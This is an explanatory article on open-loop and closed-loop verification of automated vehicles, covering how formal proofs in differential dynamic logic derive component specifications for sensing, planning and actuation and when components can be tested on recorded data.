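# Open-loop and closed-loop verification of perception and actuation in automated vehicles

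## Sensing, planning, acting, and the two ways of testing them

Open-loop and closed-loop verification are two ways of checking that an automated vehicle, or a part of one, meets its safety requirements. In an open-loop check, engineers feed a component inputs fixed in advance, such as a recorded drive, and the component's outputs don't affect its later inputs. In a closed-loop check, they do. For example, if the component brakes a real or simulated car, its next inputs depend on the car's position and speed after braking.

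Open-loop checks save effort because engineers can reuse one recording to test many versions of the software, and can collect it before the rest of the vehicle exists. But a vehicle in traffic always drives closed loop. Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, start from the view that convincing safety evidence has to come from closed-loop conditions, and that road driving alone cannot supply it because the distances required are infeasible in all but trivial cases. They propose using formal proof to break a safety requirement on the whole vehicle down into a requirement on each component, and argue that engineers can then check some of these component requirements largely in open loop. How well this works depends on the component and on the assumptions behind the recordings and the proof.

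The vehicles covered here have an automated driving system (ADS), which is hardware and software that together perform the entire driving task. Under the UN rules on driver assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, the driver must still supervise the system and its surroundings. An ADS doesn't need that supervision, but only within its operational design domain (ODD). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, defines the ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given ADS is specifically designed to function", which may include limits on place, weather, time of day or traffic. In an example from Krook and colleagues, the ODD is urban roads at up to 70 km/h and highways at up to 100 km/h.

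### The loop

Krook and colleagues divide an ADS into SENSE, PLAN and ACT components. Suppose a car is travelling along a street at 50 km/h, and a pedestrian is standing on the pavement a metre from the strip of road the car is about to drive over.

SENSE turns raw sensor signals into estimates of where the pedestrian is and how fast she is moving towards the road. PLAN combines these estimates with the car's own position and speed to compute a requested acceleration, which is negative if the car should brake. ACT turns the request into brake pressure or motor torque, which produces the actual acceleration. The car moves, the pedestrian may move too, the sensors record a slightly different scene, and the cycle repeats.

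Each component passes a few numbers to the next, and each number can be slightly wrong. Suppose the pedestrian is 46 metres ahead. SENSE places her at 46.5 metres, PLAN requests −2 m/s², and the brakes deliver −1.9 m/s². Each error is small, but it feeds into the next cycle, in which the car is slightly faster and slightly closer to her than PLAN predicted.

Not every system has these interfaces. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) studies neural networks that map images from a front-facing camera directly to a steering angle. Such a network has no explicit estimate of the pedestrian's position to compare with anything. The argument of Krook and colleagues applies to systems that keep sensing, planning and acting separate.

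### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test of SENSE in the pedestrian case could use sensor signals recorded by a car that has already driven past her. Engineers replay the signals to a new version of SENSE and compare its estimates, frame by frame, with reference data, the best available record of where she really was. If SENSE misses her for two seconds, the recording continues unchanged. *Automotive Industry Insights*, from ASAM, a standards association for the car industry, lists this kind of data replay as a technique for testing perception systems.

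One of the EU regulation's collision-avoidance tests is an example of a closed-loop test. A pedestrian target crosses the lane at 5 km/h while the complete vehicle approaches, and the vehicle must avoid hitting it at speeds up to the highest that the ADS allows. If SENSE misses the target for two seconds, the car keeps moving toward it during that time and has less road left for braking.

The regulation also defines the two terms, but only for virtual environments. In closed-loop testing, the virtual environment "takes the actions of the element-in-the-loop into account", where the element is whatever is under test, such as a system interacting with a traffic model. In open-loop testing, it does not, as with "a recorded traffic situation". The phrase "in the loop" therefore appears even in the definition of an open-loop test, and "hardware-in-the-loop" describes what is being tested (the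 final hardware, connected to a simulation) rather than how the world responds to it. The track test with the crossing target falls outside the legal definition of closed-loop testing, but it is closed-loop in the engineering sense, which includes physical tests and is used from here on. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amended the rules in March 2026, reworded several other definitions but left these two and that of the ODD unchanged.

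On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body in which governments agree on vehicle standards, adopted a wider-reaching regulation on fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The text, provisionally numbered 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months of the formal notice issued on 30 July (United Nations, 2026). Manufacturers will then have to show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). A companion UN text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), calls for a combination of virtual, track and real-world testing. Replayed recordings would presumably be part of the virtual evidence, and the manufacturer would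 have to justify them as such.

Ul Haq and colleagues tested the same three steering networks both ways, in more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation. They call open-loop testing "offline" and closed-loop testing "online". In the offline tests, each network predicted steering angles for a fixed sequence of images, and its score was the average difference between its predictions and the correct angles. In the online tests, the network steered a car in a simulator, and the researchers checked for safety violations. Whenever the offline errors were large, severe violations also occurred online, but many online violations came from networks whose offline errors were small.

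Ul Haq and colleagues' explanation is that errors accumulate over time only when the loop is closed. A network that steers half a degree too far to the left has an average error of half a degree on a recording, however long the recording is. If the same network controls a car, the car drifts towards the edge of the lane, where the camera produces images from a position that the recording never contained. The researchers also looked for conditions under which offline results would reliably match online ones, and found none that predicted agreement with a probability above 71%. These results are a serious warning against open-loop testing in general. They are less direct evidence against the proposal of Krook and colleagues, because the accuracy measure, average steering error, was not derived from a safety requirement, and the networks combined sensing and planning.

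### Three kinds of feedback

"The loop" covers at least three separate effects, and people often run them together.

Other road users react to the car. For example, a pedestrian notices that the car is slowing, takes this as an invitation to cross, and steps out. She might have waited if the car had kept its speed. Such reactions depend on another person's judgement, which makes them the hardest effects of the car's actions to reproduce in a simulator.

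The car's own movement changes what its sensors pick up. Braking alters the distance and angle to the pedestrian and gives SENSE more frames in which to find her before the car draws level with her. The view of a stationary object such as a lamp post also changes, so the effect doesn't depend on anyone reacting to the car.

ACT also contains a feedback loop. A brake controller measures how quickly the car is slowing and adjusts the pressure, since the same pressure gives a different deceleration on a slope, on a wet road or with a full load. This loop runs whether the car is on an empty test track or in a crowded street.

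| Test | Do other road users react to the car? | Does the car's motion change the sensor input? | Does the brake controller respond to the car's motion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying a recording to SENSE | No | No | No |
| Track test with a pedestrian target moving at a set speed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full braking on an empty track | Nobody is there | Yes, with no bearing on the result | Yes |
| Simulation with a traffic model | As far as the traffic model allows | Yes, in simulated form | Only if the vehicle model includes it |

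The track test in the table is a closed-loop test with one of the three paths missing, because the target keeps walking whatever the car does. A replayed recording also contains feedback, but it is fixed and comes from the car that made the recording. The pedestrian was reacting to that car, and its movements determined every camera angle. An open-loop test therefore lacks feedback from the component under test.

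### Errors that surface late

Closed-loop tests also have a weakness, because they may register a failure long after the mistake that caused it. Suppose the car in the running case can brake at 8 m/s² and takes half a second to react. It needs 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 8.5 metres from 30 km/h. The pedestrian steps out when the car is 15 metres away. At 30 km/h the car stops with more than six metres to spare, but at 50 km/h it hits her at about 29 km/h.

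In those last 15 metres every component may have worked perfectly, with SENSE registering her step at once, PLAN requesting full braking, and the brakes delivering it. The mistake was not slowing down earlier. To slow to 30 km/h by the 15-metre mark with gentle braking of 2 m/s², the car had to start braking about 46 metres before the pedestrian, a point it passed some three and a half seconds before the impact. Krook and colleagues, who use the roadside pedestrian to make the same argument, say the delay between mistake and collision can be seconds or even minutes.

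The pedestrian may never step out, in which case the car drives past at 50 km/h and a test that looks only for collisions records a success. Krook and colleagues assume that, on urban roads at 50 km/h, a pedestrian appears on the road about once in 1,000 hours of driving. At that rate, a planner that makes the wrong decision at every roadside pedestrian could go a long time without a collision. Checking the decision itself would expose the fault on the first approach, at the 46-metre mark, whether or not the pedestrian stepped out.

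### Specification, proof and the safety case

Checking a decision in this way requires an exact statement of what counts as a correct one. A formal specification is such a statement, written in a logical language that leaves no room for interpretation. For requirements about behaviour over time, engineers often use linear temporal logic, which adds to ordinary logic operators such as "always" and "eventually". The requirement that the car never hits a pedestrian becomes

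□¬*collision*

where □ means "always", ¬ means "not", and *collision* is a condition that is true at any moment when an impact is taking place. The formula holds for a drive if *collision* is false at every moment of it. Differential dynamic logic, a language for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, offers another way to write the requirement: [*M*]¬*collision*, which means that no behaviour of the model *M* leads to a collision.

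Testing can refute a formula like this but cannot establish it. One collision is enough to show that it is false. A thousand drives without one leave open the drive in which the pedestrian sets off a tenth of a second later, and there are infinitely many such variations. A formal proof covers all of them at once. Engineers describe the components and the environment in a formal language, and a computer program checks that no combination of events the description permits can lead to a collision. (In a variant called synthesis, the program constructs the planner itself, so that the result satisfies the specification from the outset.)

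However, the proof applies only to the model. If the model limits pedestrians to a certain speed, the proof covers every speed within that limit and every moment at which a pedestrian might step out, but it does not cover a pedestrian who runs faster. Engineers have to determine by testing or other empirical means whether real pedestrians, sensors and brakes stay within the model's limits.

The safety case is the document that brings these different kinds of support together. Krook and colleagues, following a British defence standard, define it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. It starts from a broad claim, such as that the ADS is safe with respect to pedestrians. This claim is split into narrower ones until each rests directly on a piece of evidence, such as a test report or a proof. "Safe" rarely means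 free of all risk. The EU regulation requires the absence of unreasonable risk, which it defines by comparison with a manually driven vehicle in similar service. The new UN regulation also centres on a safety case.

Krook and colleagues sketch a safety case for pedestrians in which a machine-checked proof is the only evidence for one claim, that the component models together rule out a collision. Three other claims, one each for SENSE, PLAN and ACT, limit how often the real component may deviate from its model, and these need other kinds of evidence. The safety case also assumes limits on how pedestrians move, without evidence for them. Krook and colleagues note that someone would still have to validate this assumption for the roads where the vehicle may drive.

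## Deriving component specifications from a vehicle safety requirement

Krook and colleagues begin with a requirement on the whole vehicle, R1: "There are no impacts with pedestrians." No component can meet R1 by itself, because whether the car hits someone depends on what SENSE, PLAN and ACT all do over several seconds and on what the pedestrian does meanwhile. So they write four small models, one for each component and one for the road environment. Their argument relies on a proof that a vehicle whose components behave as modeled never hits a pedestrian. Given such a proof, each component model can serve as the specification for the real component.

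### The four models

The positions of the car and the pedestrian along the road are x and x_p, and the car's speed and acceleration are v and a. A hat marks an estimate, so x̂_p is SENSE's estimate of x_p. PLAN requests an acceleration a_req, which should lie between a_min (full braking, a negative number) and a_max. The arrow means "if … then", and ∧ means "and".

M1 describes PLAN:

¬safe → a_req = a_min

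If the situation is not *safe*, PLAN requests full braking. While *safe* holds, M1 doesn't restrict PLAN's request. Krook and colleagues leave the condition *safe* open, but suggest that it could fail whenever some acceleration that PLAN might choose now would later make it impossible to stop before the pedestrian. The condition therefore has to account for what could happen later. Krook (2022), in his thesis *Formal Methods and Safety for Automated Vehicles*, gives the example of a car approaching a green light, which has to drive so that it can still either pass in time or stop if the light turns amber.

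M2 describes the road environment:

v ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ v_p ≤ 10

The car never reverses, and the pedestrian moves towards the road at a speed v_p between 0 and 10. Krook and colleagues give no unit, which makes a large difference to how far the pedestrian can move while the car stops. Full braking from 70 km/h at 8 m/s² takes about 2.4 seconds, in which a pedestrian covers 24 metres at 10 m/s (a sprint) but less than 7 metres at 10 km/h (a jog). A planner that allows for everything M2 permits must slow down for anyone who could reach the car's path before it stops, so a wider limit in M2 makes the proof cover more people but also makes the car drive more slowly. M2 also limits only the sideways speed. Someone walking along the road towards the car at 1.5 m/s would shorten the gap by another 3.6 metres in those 2.4 seconds, so a real proof would need to limit speed along the road too.

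M3 describes SENSE:

(x_p ≤ range → x̂_p − x_p ≤ ε) ∧ (x_p ≥ x → x̂_p ≥ x)

If the pedestrian is within sensor range, SENSE places her at most ε further away than she really is, and if she is in front of the car, SENSE places her in front of the car. (The comparison of x_p with the range makes sense only if x_p there means her distance from the car.)

M4 describes ACT:

a_min ≤ a_req ≤ a_max → a ≤ a_req + δ

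If the request is within the car's limits, the achieved acceleration exceeds the requested acceleration by at most δ. When the request is to brake, the car's deceleration therefore falls short of the requested deceleration by at most δ.

M3 and M4 limit errors in one direction only. SENSE may place the pedestrian ten metres too close, and ACT may brake harder than PLAN commanded. That is enough for R1, because both errors make the car stop earlier. They could still annoy passengers or cause a rear-end collision, but R1 doesn't cover those outcomes. Even a car that stays parked satisfies R1, so engineers need other requirements for everything it leaves out.

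M3 is also coarse because its ε is the same at every distance. With ε at one metre and a range of 100 metres, a two-metre error on a pedestrian 90 metres away breaks the specification, although a car doing 50 km/h has about 75 metres to spare. None of the four models limits the error in the pedestrian's estimated speed, although the estimate appears in the list of parameters, so a proof from M1 to M4 can't rely on it. PLAN has to assume that a person standing at the kerb might set off at the top speed in M2. This fits the paper's aim that the car should allow for what might happen as well as what is happening, but an engineer who wants PLAN to use the speed estimate must add a clause to M3.

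### What the proof adds

Write M for the four models taken together. The claim to prove is then [M]¬*collision*. (M also needs the laws of motion that turn acceleration into speed and speed into position, which the 2022 argument leaves implicit.)

If the real SENSE never produces an output that M3 forbids, PLAN and ACT stay within M1 and M4 respectively, and traffic stays within M2, then M permits every behaviour of the real vehicle. The proof covers every behaviour that M permits, so the vehicle satisfies R1. This also removes the need for a separate argument that the component requirements are together sufficient for R1.

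Without a proof, engineers split the vehicle requirement by judgement and reviewers check the result. Krook and colleagues note that the component requirements may allow something the vehicle requirement forbids, or omit something it requires. In either case, the car can crash even though every component passes its own tests. Reviewers struggle to spot such gaps in a feedback loop, where each component's errors affect the next cycle.

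The models translate easily into contracts, which specify what a component may assume about its inputs and what it must then guarantee about its outputs. M4 nearly has this form already. ACT may assume that the request lies between a_min and a_max, and must then guarantee an acceleration of at most a_req + δ. PLAN must therefore never request an acceleration outside those limits. Similarly, PLAN may assume that SENSE's estimates obey M3, so the team that builds SENSE must ensure that they do. In his thesis, Krook likewise finds that a safety argument for a planner puts formal requirements on the vehicle's other subsystems and on its surroundings.

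With contracts in place, each team can choose its own technology and test its own component, in some cases without the feedback loop. Because real components sometimes fail, the safety case also assigns each component a share of the permitted failure probability.

According to Krook and colleagues, some ways of dividing up a system may be hard to model formally, and a specification derived from the proof may be very hard to verify. Either problem could force a costly redesign. But attempting a proof early in a project can expose design flaws that would cost much more to find in vehicle tests.

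### A stopping-distance example

A small calculation shows how the tolerances in M3 and M4 work their way into PLAN's specification. Suppose the car is doing 70 km/h, or 19.44 m/s, and can brake at 8 m/s². (The example ignores reaction time, and the pedestrian doesn't move along the road.) The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration:

19.44² / (2 × 8) ≈ 23.6 m

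Now let δ be 1 m/s². When PLAN requests −8 m/s², ACT may deliver only −7 m/s² and still satisfy M4, so PLAN must allow for a braking distance of 19.44² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27.0 metres. If ε is 1 metre, a pedestrian whom SENSE places 28 metres ahead may be only 27 metres ahead. The car must therefore start braking when her estimated distance is about 28 metres.

In general, with b for full braking as a positive number, PLAN may treat the situation as safe only while

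x̂_p − x − ε ≥ v² / (2(b − δ))

This inequality is the core of a proof that the car stops before reaching the pedestrian. By M3, the true gap is at least x̂_p − x − ε, so while the inequality holds, the true gap is at least the worst-case braking distance. When the two sides become equal, PLAN requests full braking. By M4, the car then slows at b − δ or more, so each metre of travel shortens the remaining braking distance by at least a metre. The gap therefore stays at least as long as the remaining braking distance until the car stops.

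| Speed | No errors | δ = 1 m/s² | δ = 1 m/s² and ε = 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.3 m | 5.0 m | 6.0 m |
| 50 km/h | 12.1 m | 13.8 m | 14.8 m |
| 70 km/h | 23.6 m | 27.0 m | 28.0 m |
| 100 km/h | 48.2 m | 55.1 m | 56.1 m |

The position error adds one metre at any speed, but the distance added by weak braking grows with the square of the speed. At 100 km/h, halving δ would save 3.7 metres, while perfect position estimates would save only one. Because both tolerances appear in the same inequality, engineers can loosen one, tighten the other, and immediately check whether the proof still holds.

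The inequality also ties speed to sensor range. M3 says nothing useful about a pedestrian who is beyond the range, so PLAN can't count on learning of her before she comes within it. To be able to stop for her, the car must keep its speed to

v ≤ √(2(b − δ)(range − ε))

With the same tolerances, a range of 28 metres allows 70 km/h and a range of 20 metres only about 59 km/h. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h with a range of 40 metres. SENSE reports the pedestrian as soon as she is within range, PLAN requests full braking at once, and ACT delivers 7 m/s². The car hits her at more than 50 km/h even though every component has met its specification. A theorem prover could not complete a proof of R1 for this car, and the failed attempt would lead the engineers to add a speed limit, extend the range, or use a version of *safe* that allows for people whom SENSE can't yet see.

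### What was proved for a real design

Krook and colleagues use deliberately abstract models and assume that a proof of R1 exists. For PLAN, they refer to a safety controller. The proofs for that controller are in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022), and were done with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic.

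Their design has two controllers. A nominal controller does the ordinary driving and proposes an acceleration. A much simpler safety controller either passes the proposal on or replaces it with full braking. The proof assumes only that the proposed acceleration lies within fixed bounds, so the nominal controller can be any algorithm, including a learned one that nobody could verify. The requirement is that the car must not exceed a critical speed at or beyond a critical position. For a stop line or a person on the road, the critical speed is zero.

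The safety controller runs at least once every T seconds. In the basic design, with A for the nominal controller's strongest acceleration and b for full braking, it lets a proposal through only if the distance to the critical position is at least

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)² / (2b)

The first two terms give the distance the car covers in one cycle if it accelerates as hard as possible, and the last gives the distance it then needs to stop. At 70 km/h, with T at 0.1 seconds, A at 2 m/s² and b at 8 m/s², the sum is 26.1 metres. This is about 2.5 metres more than the 23.6 metres in the stopping-distance example for the same car without errors, because that example did not include the delay of up to one cycle.

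Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian proved the design safe with a loop invariant, a property that holds at the start, remains true after every cycle, and implies the requirement. Their invariant is that the car can still stop before the critical position. The proof covers drives of any length because each cycle preserves the invariant. It also covers every car with positive T, A and b because they are symbols in the proof.

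They proved five variants. Two of them replace the worst-case acceleration in the check with the proposed acceleration, which makes the controller less jumpy. The first version of that check gave too short a distance when the car stopped partway through a cycle, because the formula treated the car as if it went on to roll backwards. For example, a car at 1 m/s that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 17 centimetres to stop, but with a cycle of one second and full braking of 5 m/s², the faulty formula gives minus 10 centimetres. They corrected the check by treating this case separately. They note that the faulty formula would have passed verification under a slightly different model, which considers the car's state only at the end of each full cycle.

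The assumptions behind the proofs then became requirements on the neighbouring functions. The nominal controller must keep its proposals within bounds. The function that assesses the traffic situation must supply a critical position before which the car can still stop, and vehicle control must follow the safe acceleration. The assumption that the car never rolls backwards became a possible limit on the ODD, since it could fail on a steep, slippery road. This process applies the break-down that Krook and colleagues describe to an actual design.

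It covers less than R1, though. In the model, the car follows every request exactly, so δ is zero, and there is no term for position error. Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian leave disturbances and delays to future work, and say that the hard part is finding invariants that keep such proofs manageable. Selvaraj (2022), in his thesis *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods*, adds that they assumed without proof that a car that respects the critical position and speed avoids a collision. So the proofs are solid support for something like M1, but they don't show that M1 to M4 together imply R1.

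Other techniques can handle both kinds of error together. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) considers a controller that acts on an imperfect state estimate while a disturbance affects the system's motion. The method searches for the worst combination of estimation error and disturbance, which are similar to ε and δ, but only up to a fixed time horizon, a limit the KeYmaera X proofs don't have.

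### Proofs that succeed for the wrong reason

*On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) shows that a bad model can lead to a proof that a faulty controller is safe, using the example of a car that has to stop for a stationary obstacle.

Every model of a car's surroundings has to exclude some situations. No controller can avoid an obstacle that appears one metre in front of a fast car, so the modeller assumes that the obstacle is always far enough away for the car to stop. Differential dynamic logic discards any run that violates this assumption, so the proof covers only the remaining runs.

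Consider a seriously flawed safety controller that lets the car accelerate for another cycle if the car won't reach the obstacle during that cycle, ignoring the distance it will then need to brake. Suppose the car is stationary one metre from the obstacle, a cycle lasts one second, and the nominal controller proposes 1.8 m/s². The check succeeds, but by the end of the cycle the car has moved 0.9 metres and is moving at 1.8 m/s. To stop in the remaining 0.1 metres, it would have to brake at about 16 m/s², twice the full braking in the earlier example.

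A real obstacle would stay where it was, and the car would hit it. In the model, the filter applies again at the start of the next cycle, and an obstacle 0.1 metres ahead no longer passes it. This leaves only the runs in which the obstacle has moved further away. KeYmaera X therefore correctly confirms that the car in the model never goes past the obstacle. The controller has exploited what the paper calls a friendly environment.

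The faulty proof used too weak an invariant, that the car has not yet passed the obstacle. This is still true at 0.1 metres and 1.8 m/s, when the crash is already unavoidable. The proposed remedy is to have the prover check an extra condition, that in every state the invariant allows, the assumptions permit the obstacle to stay where it is. The weak invariant fails this condition. With a stronger invariant, that the car can still stop, the faulty controller can no longer pass because its own actions violate the invariant. A corrected controller adds the braking distance to its check. In the example, with a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 3 m/s², it requires 1.67 metres but has only one, so it brakes. With that correction, the proof succeeds and meets the extra condition.

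Assumptions can also be so strong that the safety controller never has to act. Suppose the modeller assumes that the nominal controller never proposes an acceleration that would carry the car further in one cycle than its current braking distance. Together with the assumption about the obstacle, this already keeps the car from reaching the obstacle, so the faulty safety controller passes again. In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other and the filter discards every behaviour. The proof then establishes nothing, because any claim is trivially true when no behaviours remain.

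A common precaution is to prove that at least one course of events satisfies the model's assumptions. This catches contradictory assumptions but misses cases where many courses of events satisfy them and none tests the controller. A better check is to remove the controller from the model and try the proof again. If the requirement still holds, the original proof is not evidence that the controller works. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues turn this idea into a second condition that KeYmaera X can check along with the main claim.

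In the argument about M1 to M4, the danger lies mainly in M2. If M2 says that a pedestrian steps out only when the car can still stop, a planner with a bad definition of *safe* could be accepted, as the paper's example shows. Testing wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the real PLAN would exactly match a specification that was itself wrong. The two conditions guard only against these two errors.

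The basic design of Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian avoids the friendly environment. Its invariant is the same condition as its assumption about the critical position, so the obstacle can always stay where it is without violating the assumption. When a new obstacle appears, however, the assumption requires the traffic-assessment function to supply a position before which the car can stop. That function can't guarantee this alone, because it can only report what is there. Whether the car can stop also depends on its speed and on how far its sensors see, as the stopping-distance example showed.

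### Case studies

Krook and colleagues conclude that case studies of complex systems are needed to validate their approach. Several groups have since applied formal proof to automated driving. Each study below covers part of the process, but none takes a requirement like R1 through a proof that includes sensing and braking errors and then to separate tests of a real SENSE, PLAN and ACT.

An earlier case in Selvaraj's thesis shows that the gap between levels of requirements is a practical problem. Existing software that manages the stages of an automated lane change was checked against the requirement that the car always moves to the side it has indicated. Two tools that search all the states of a model found a violation, and reviews and simulation confirmed that it was a real bug. A third tool, which checks source code against contracts for each function, couldn't check the requirement directly.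 Engineers first had to break it down into conditions on individual functions, and when a proof failed, they needed detailed analysis to tell whether the code or the contracts were at fault.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved in KeYmaera X that two cars driving one behind the other don't collide if they follow Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for the distance a car should keep and how it should react when that distance becomes too short. They then turned the model into Python code through steps that preserve the proof, and generated monitors, small programs that check during a run whether the cars still behave as modelled. The monitors matter for component specifications because they detect when a proof stops applying. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, extended the logic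 to handle contracts and fallback controllers, and used it to prove the safety of a design for pulling over.

In *Code-Level Safety Verification for Automated Driving*, Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2024) verified safety properties of an adaptive cruise control program directly in its source code. This addresses whether a real PLAN behaves like its model in the 2022 argument.

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a car on a single-lane highway, with another car ahead or behind, never collides, however long the trip and even if its reaction time and braking force vary within bounds. They based the proof on the written description of a public case study in which a neural network drives the car. But the network supplied with the case study chose its actions in a different form, and "brake" in the simulator only lowered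 the target speed by one step. A car doing 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s sped up after "brake" because its new target was 15 m/s. In the terms used here, the simulated ACT violated M4, so the proof no longer applied. When the researchers trained a new network that could brake directly, their verification tool still found 538 cases of unsafe behaviour in the simulator's default setting.

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of how often real software stays within a proved model. Ishii studied the part of Autoware, an open-source driving system, that turns a planned path into steering and acceleration. Ishii used KeYmaera X to prove that an abstract model of this controller keeps the vehicle close to its path and can bring it to the next waypoint at an acceptable speed. Ishii then ran the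 real software on 163 driving tasks in each of two simulators, split the logs into short segments, each ending at a waypoint, and checked whether each segment met the model's assumptions.

With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s, 83.9% of the stretches met all the assumptions in the simpler simulator and 77.3% in the more detailed one. The vehicle reached its waypoint in every one of those stretches, as proved. The proof does not cover the other stretches, although the vehicle sometimes reached the waypoint in those too. When Ishii tightened the position tolerance to 0.05 metres, the theorem became stronger but applied to the real software in only 63.9% and 43.7% of the stretches.

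## When a component can be tested without the feedback loop

Once a proof has produced a specification for each component, engineers still have to find out whether the real component meets it. A check on recorded or scripted inputs carries over to the road if three premises hold:

1. The specification refers only to the component's own inputs and outputs.
2. The component meets the specification for every input history that its assumption allows.
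3. In the closed loop, the component never receives an input history outside that assumption.

It follows that the component meets its specification in the closed loop.

An input history is everything the component has received since it started, so the premises also cover components with memory. Every drive gives the component some input history. By premise 3 that history lies within the assumption, so by premise 2 the component's output is acceptable. This holds whatever caused the history. The pedestrian may have stepped out because the car slowed down, or the camera may have an odd view of her because of the component's own earlier mistake. The component would produce the same output if the same signals were replayed from a disk.

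That holds only if the recording includes everything that affects the output. If SENSE drops frames when the computer is busy, processor load is also an input, and a replay on an idle workstation does not reproduce it.

Premise 1 also needs a slightly generous reading. M3 compares SENSE's estimate with the pedestrian's true position, which SENSE never receives. Engineers can still evaluate M3 on a recording, because reference data supply the true position and nothing SENSE does during the replay can alter it. The premise rules out specifications about the consequences of an output. For example, engineers cannot tell from a recording whether the car would have stopped in time with a new version of SENSE, because the recorded car's braking depended on the old one.

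Krook and colleagues argue component by component and don't state a general criterion. These premises are the assumptions their argument needs. Premise 1 can be checked by reading the formula. Premise 3 has to be established from the proof and from knowledge of the roads. Open-loop tests provide evidence about premise 2, but a finite set of tests can only sample the histories that premise covers.

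### Contracts that depend on each other

Premise 3 looks circular. PLAN relies on SENSE to keep the position error within ε. SENSE may work only up to some speed, and the car's speed depends on PLAN and ACT. ACT relies on PLAN to keep requests within the car's limits. If each component works correctly only while the others do, it isn't obvious that any of them will.

The worry is justified if a contract applies to a drive as a whole. *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* (2023) gives a common definition of this kind, in which the component must ensure its guarantee G on every run where its environment satisfies the assumption A. Suppose SENSE has the contract "if the car never exceeds 70 km/h, the position error never exceeds one metre", and the rest of the vehicle has the contract "if the position error never exceeds one metre, the car never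 exceeds 70 km/h". Now SENSE makes a six-metre error at second 5, which causes the car to reach 80 km/h at second 6. Neither contract has been broken. SENSE's contract required nothing on this drive, even at second 5, because the car later exceeded 70 km/h. The other contract required nothing because the error exceeded one metre.

The fix is to apply each contract at every time step, so that G must hold now if A has held so far. SENSE then breaks its contract at second 5, when the car is still below 70 km/h. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) uses contracts of this type.

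Such contracts avoid circular reasoning because no component relies on anything that happens after its own output. Suppose that all guarantees have held up to the end of some cycle. In the next cycle, SENSE works on signals that depend on the car's motion so far, so its assumption holds and its estimate is within ε. PLAN receives this estimate and makes a permitted request. ACT receives a request within its limits and delivers nearly the acceleration requested. Every guarantee therefore still holds at the end of the cycle, and the same reasoning applies to the following one. If the guarantees hold when the drive begins, they hold throughout.

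*Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), which applies related reasoning to computer networks, traces proofs by induction over time for circular contracts back to Misra and Chandy in 1981. A similar proof works for cars, even though they move continuously. *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) divides time into short intervals of equal length and shows that if all guarantees hold during one interval, they hold during the next.

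The proof applies only until the first violation. After SENSE has broken M3 once, the car may be in a situation that the proof doesn't cover, and the other contracts no longer guarantee safety. Until the first violation, every component behaves as modelled, so SENSE meets only situations that a properly working vehicle can get into. Engineers who want to know how often SENSE is the first to fail therefore don't need recordings of the unusual positions a car reaches after something has gone wrong.

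### Planning, sensing and acting

M1 requires PLAN to request full braking whenever the situation is not *safe*. Because M1 is a simple condition relating inputs to outputs, Krook and colleagues conclude that engineers can do much of its verification in open loop. Although *safe* is a condition about the future, PLAN computes it from current values. In the stopping-distance example with both tolerances, a car at 70 km/h must request full braking once the pedestrian's estimated distance falls below 28 metres. A test can feed PLAN a speed of 19.44 m/s and a distance of 27 metres and check that the request is −8 m/s². The test does not need to check what the car does next, because the proof already covers it.

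PLAN's inputs are a few numbers, so engineers can generate millions of combinations, including some that nobody would stage on a track. Sometimes they can even verify the source code for all inputs, as Nenchev and colleagues did for a cruise control program. Premise 2 is therefore achievable for PLAN in a way that it isn't for SENSE. The word "much" in the 2022 verdict still matters, because a safety controller also has to run on time on the vehicle's own computer, alongside everything else, and cope with hardware faults. For these requirements, the 2022 argument relies on ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems.

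Planning is harder to check when the planner has memory. Suppose PLAN, once it has started braking, keeps braking until the car stands still. Its output then depends on a sequence of speeds and distances, and a scripted sequence can be physically absurd, with the car speeding up while PLAN requests full braking. If PLAN meets M1 even on absurd sequences, no further assumption is needed. If it doesn't, the engineers may want to assume that the car's speed follows PLAN's requests to within δ. But the allowed inputs then depend on PLAN's earlier outputs, which a script written in advance can't take into account. The test needs at least a small simulation of the car's motion, which makes it closed-loop again, though the simulation involves only arithmetic and no cameras or traffic.

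For SENSE, engineers can check M3 "to a large extent" on recorded data, provided that the recorded events stay within M2, the model of the road environment. If SENSE loses track of someone running faster than M2 allows, the error does not count against it, because the proof does not cover people moving that fast.

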